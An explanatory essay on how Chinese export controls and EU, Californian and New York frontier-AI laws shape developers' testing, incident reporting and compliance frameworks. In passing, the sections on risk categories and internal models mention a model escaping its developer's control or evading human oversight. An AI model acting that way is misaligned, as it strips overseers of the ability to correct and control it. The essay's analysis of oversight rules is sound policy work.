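China has proposed export controls that would not require its developers to know anyone's nationality. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a draft of 16 October covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict the deployment of listed models overseas but exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It would also exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

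Under these rules, a Chinese developer could serve a Brazilian user from a data centre in China without checking the user's nationality, but it might need a licence to install a restricted model in a data centre in Brazil. A company knows where it has put its copies of a model, so it would have to do almost no identity checking to comply. The American order of June, by contrast, prohibited the Brazilian from using Fable 5 wherever the computers were.

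The two governments chose to control different things partly because they had different aims. A government that fears foreigners will use a model to break into computers gains little by keeping the weights in the country if anyone can still send the model requests. An exemption for apps makes more sense for a government that wants its companies to sell AI services abroad without giving away the technology behind them. The United States once took a similar approach. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply.

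China's approach could still force its developers to divide or withdraw a product. Some countries require companies to process certain data locally. If the Chinese authorities refused a licence for the newest model, a developer could obey both governments only by running an older or unrestricted model in such a country, or by giving up that business.

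## Duties to test, document and report

Most law specific to frontier AI leaves the model's design to the developer, but requires the developer to look for dangers, explain how it manages them, guard the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the authorities. A company can try to perform these duties for one country only, and whether people elsewhere benefit depends on the duty. Anyone can read a report on a public website, for example, but only the regulator sees a confidential filing.

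### Three similar laws

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against attack, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, but the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice gives more. Companies that sign the chapter write a safety framework, test each model, and send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), they must also base each decision to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act but must show compliance in some other way. Slaughter and May note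 that even following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents, and they must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

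New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's SB 53. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million and a later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The two states' rules converged because New York, the stricter state, relaxed its law before companies had to decide whether to follow it everywhere.

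| | AI Act and its code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Models | Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or chosen by the AI Office | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Any size | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
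| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The European rules cover many more models than California's. CSIS reports that, by Epoch AI's estimates as of May 2026, only three models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and around 15 took between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as McCandlish said, California doesn't require a report on them.

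Congress may yet replace the state laws. A House draft from June would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced on 23 July, would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Anthropic opposes pre-emption unless Congress passes an equally rigorous federal regime. State duties continue unless Congress enacts one of these proposals, and the EU's duties would continue even then.

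### Public reports and confidential filings

Under SB 53, the report on a new model must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer publishes all this on its website, where regulators in other countries can also read it.

Like the EU's summary of training content, the report is available to foreign readers without any decision by the company. A developer may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, and foreign readers get the same redacted text. If the report is false, California can seek a penalty under its law, but a foreign government such as Kenya's can't.

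The EU's code relies more on confidential reporting. Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, but must publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The EU therefore gets more detail than California requires companies to publish, but people outside the EU may see little of it.

Incident reports are also mostly private. California exempts them from its public records law, though officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised totals. A foreign regulator might therefore learn of a serious incident only months later, and not be told which company was involved.

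A company's internal response to an incident is harder to confine to one jurisdiction. If all three laws covered the same incident, a company that wanted a single procedure would report within 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk, within two days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within 72 hours otherwise. The company can satisfy all the deadlines by meeting the shortest one that applies.

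OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar process, with one plan for detecting, investigating and containing safety incidents. OpenAI works out which laws require a report, and who should receive it, only after the investigation. In effect, the process differs by jurisdiction only at the last step, and by then any repair to a shared model can benefit all its users.

### What a company learns from a test

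A test for dangerous abilities measures what a model can do, and developers usually deploy the same weights in every country. If a European rule leads a developer to discover that its model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, the developer also knows this about the model it sells in Ohio. It can use that knowledge in later decisions about the model and its successors.

The code also requires signatories to do some open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of working through fixed questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes this requirement and lists the four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.

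A legal duty to test benefits people elsewhere only if the company would not have run the test anyway. Anthropic has had a voluntary safety policy since 2023 and describes the EU's required frameworks as building on it. For weapons and cyberattacks, it is therefore hard to separate the law's effect from existing practice.

Manipulation is a better test because the EU code lists it and SB 53 does not. Anthropic did not include manipulation among the risks covered when it introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but it does now. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its voluntary Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its new legal document includes harmful manipulation. The EU code is the most likely reason in both cases.

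The change in practice may be small. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has defined levels of danger for the other three risks but not for this one. It also believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Anthropic's voluntary policy still has no threshold for manipulation. The European category now appears in documents that cover models sold worldwide, but there is little evidence so far that it has changed the models.

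### Where safeguards apply

If a test finds a danger, the developer still has to decide where to apply a safeguard. It could retrain the model for everyone or put a filter only on European accounts.

For the gravest risks, a filter applied only in Europe would be a weak response, because attackers could use the unfiltered version from elsewhere. They could have done the same if Anthropic had limited Fable 5's new classifier to some countries. A developer that accounts for this in its risk assessment will struggle to argue that a Europe-only filter makes the risk to Europe acceptable. The requirement to reduce risk therefore favours worldwide safeguards even when a local filter costs almost nothing.

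Some risks are more local. If a model gave false voting instructions to people in one country, a safeguard for that country's users might be enough. But a foreign group running an influence campaign could still use the model from another country.

Security against theft is just as hard to confine to one jurisdiction. The code requires it throughout the model's life, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), whereas SB 53 requires it only for unreleased weights.

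### Reviews before release

The US government has also arranged to test some models before release. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, agreed in 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, an executive order set up a wider framework for giving the government early access to models, but left participation voluntary.

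If American officials needed 30 days to test a finished model, and the developer planned to launch it everywhere on the same day, customers in Brazil would also wait 30 days. The delay would be shorter if the officials could test while the company ran its own final checks. But if the officials found a fault and the company corrected the weights, customers in Brazil would get the corrected model too.

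A developer could in principle launch a model in Brazil before the American review finished. An American company would have good reason not to, since the US government showed in June that it could order a model's withdrawal within days of its launch. The delay from a foreign regulator's review is easier to confine to that regulator's market. If the EU took 30 days to examine a model, the company could launch in the United States at once and in Europe after the review.

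A compulsory review might have more effect on safety. Slaughter and May suggest that outside testing before release could have greater force than the AI Act, which generally leaves testing to providers, who have a reason to release quickly when competition is close. The Senate draft would go further than the June arrangements by letting the federal government block models it considers unsafe. If the government could also stop American companies from selling those models abroad, one country's decision would apply worldwide, even if the companies could easily make separate versions for different markets.

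State legislators have been reluctant to require outside testing. Earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act made outside evaluation compulsory, but the final versions only require developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. The EU code requires outside evaluation, but a company can skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe or if the company can't find suitable experts. Illinois legislators went further by approving SB 315, which makes outside evaluation compulsory. Evaluators who test the weights for Illinois will learn about the model that everyone else uses, but people elsewhere will benefit only if the company publishes the findings or acts on them.

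### Models used only inside the company

A developer may use a model for months in its own research before releasing it, or may never release it. A product can't harm customers who don't have it, but someone could steal the model, or it could escape its developer's control.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The developer must also review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

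The state keeps the summaries confidential and restricts them to officials who need the information. The public report is due only when the company lets outsiders use a model, so the public may know nothing about a powerful internal model. If the developer improves its precautions, people everywhere are safer, even though only Californian officials may know about the improvement.

The European rules are less clear about internal models, because many of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. The code does include safety measures for a model's whole life, and a company that later sells the model in Europe has to account for earlier risks. OpenAI's legal framework commits the company to much less for internal models than for released ones. It covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that they evade oversight, in terms that closely follow the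 Californian wording.

### How companies organise their paperwork

OpenAI wrote one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as both the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. It defines severe harm by California's figures, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and includes the EU's category of manipulation.

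Some parts apply only to Europe. OpenAI promises to update its report on a model if new evidence seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, but only for models subject to the AI Act. It will consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", while an American company is responsible for complying with SB 53.

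An EU-only update could still help Americans who use the same model, because new evidence about its risks applies to them too. But OpenAI could correct a report for the AI Office without publishing the correction. The separate boards matter less, since both companies depend on the same engineers and model.

OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) announced the legal document on 28 May, it called the older framework the foundation of its approach and said that the framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic similarly has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary policy. Where the law requires something that the voluntary policy does not cover, Anthropic puts it in a separate document.

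Both companies therefore keep legal duties apart from voluntary promises, and neither writes a separate public framework for each jurisdiction. Anthropic says it does this to keep its policy focused on the most serious risks. SB 53 may give companies another reason. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes under that law, so it risks a penalty if it breaks any promise in the framework. It can change its more ambitious promises more freely if it keeps them in a voluntary policy.

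The legal document still has some value for people outside California and Europe. Anthropic argues that SB 53 prevents companies from quietly abandoning safety commitments as competition grows. A developer can revise its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days. Airbnb faced no such requirement when it took away some customers' right to have their data deleted.

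Other companies' practices are less clear. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the EU code with one published safety framework each from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All three frameworks predate SB 53, so the comparison doesn't show whether those companies have since written separate legal documents, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

One document can serve two laws because the laws are similar. CSIS doubts that this similarity is a Brussels effect. Many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups helped shape the European and American rules. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported an earlier Californian bill and then led part of the work on the EU code. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also influenced the computing thresholds in both sets of rules. Companies had already adopted many of the practices that legislators later required, so the influence went in several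 directions.

### One package for many regulators

Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that Europe's influence on AI will come mainly from companies' duties to evaluate their models for the AI Office, document the results and report incidents. If other regulators accept the same evidence, companies won't have to prepare a new package for each of them. European methods could then spread even to countries that never copied the AI Act.

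Christoph's argument depends on *V*, the verification cost in the earlier formula. A regulator in Tokyo could judge the evidence without repeating the tests if a standard evaluation summary stated which version of the model the testers examined, how much access they had, how they tried to draw out dangerous abilities, and which statistical tests they used. But if the AI Office accepts reports in any format, other regulators will write their own templates, the company may have to prepare five packages, and the EU's work would become "jurisdiction-specific paperwork".

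Christoph thinks the argument applies best to countries that import AI. A country that wants its own AI industry may prefer its own tests, even expensive ones, because they build local expertise.

OpenAI's joint framework, published three months after Christoph's article, partly supports this argument, since OpenAI found it worthwhile to answer two regulators in one document. But those regulators had asked for similar things, and OpenAI still added provisions for Europe. The framework also doesn't show that a regulator in a third country would accept European evidence in place of its own tests.

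Writing a separate document for Europe may also take so little work that a company gains little from using one package. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), from an American group that evaluates AI models, is a free template based mainly on the EU code. It has sample text and blank sections for a developer to fill in, although METR warns that it may not meet every requirement of the code. With a template like this, lawyers could produce a European framework without changing how engineers test or release models anywhere.

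In the past, companies' published frameworks have been a poor guide to what they do. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. SaferAI gave the highest-scoring company 34% for risk management. These ratings mostly predate enforcement of the current laws, so they reflect how little companies did under voluntary commitments and don't measure their response to the laws.

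Regulators can make it riskier for a company to produce an empty document. The Commission can now examine a model directly and compare its findings with the company's report. In California, the law protects employees who report dangers from retaliation, but the penalty is small for a large developer. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion, a fine of 1 million is 0.005% of turnover, while the maximum under the AI Act is 3%.

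Even if developers report honestly, their documents may change little, because the American laws mostly let developers set their own standards. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it decides whether a model is dangerous, but doesn't set a level of danger at which the developer must stop. New York's legislators removed a rule from the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models. A developer can follow the same framework worldwide and still accept risks that one of the governments would reject.

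### Companies that cite the AI Act

Some evidence suggests that companies outside Europe are paying attention to the Act. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of disclosures by almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of the companies that cited the Act were headquartered outside the EU, with more of them in the United States than in any other country.

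"Nearly half" refers only to companies that cited the Act, so the finding depends on how many did. If 300 of the 3,000 companies had cited it, fewer than 150 would have been from outside the EU, or under 5% of the sample. The share also depends on which countries the sampled companies came from.

An American bank that uses AI to assess customers in Germany has a legal reason to mention the Act, regardless of how it operates in Texas. Other companies may mention it to warn investors about fines. Neither reason means that a company must follow the Act outside Europe, and the article cautions that influence is different from impact.
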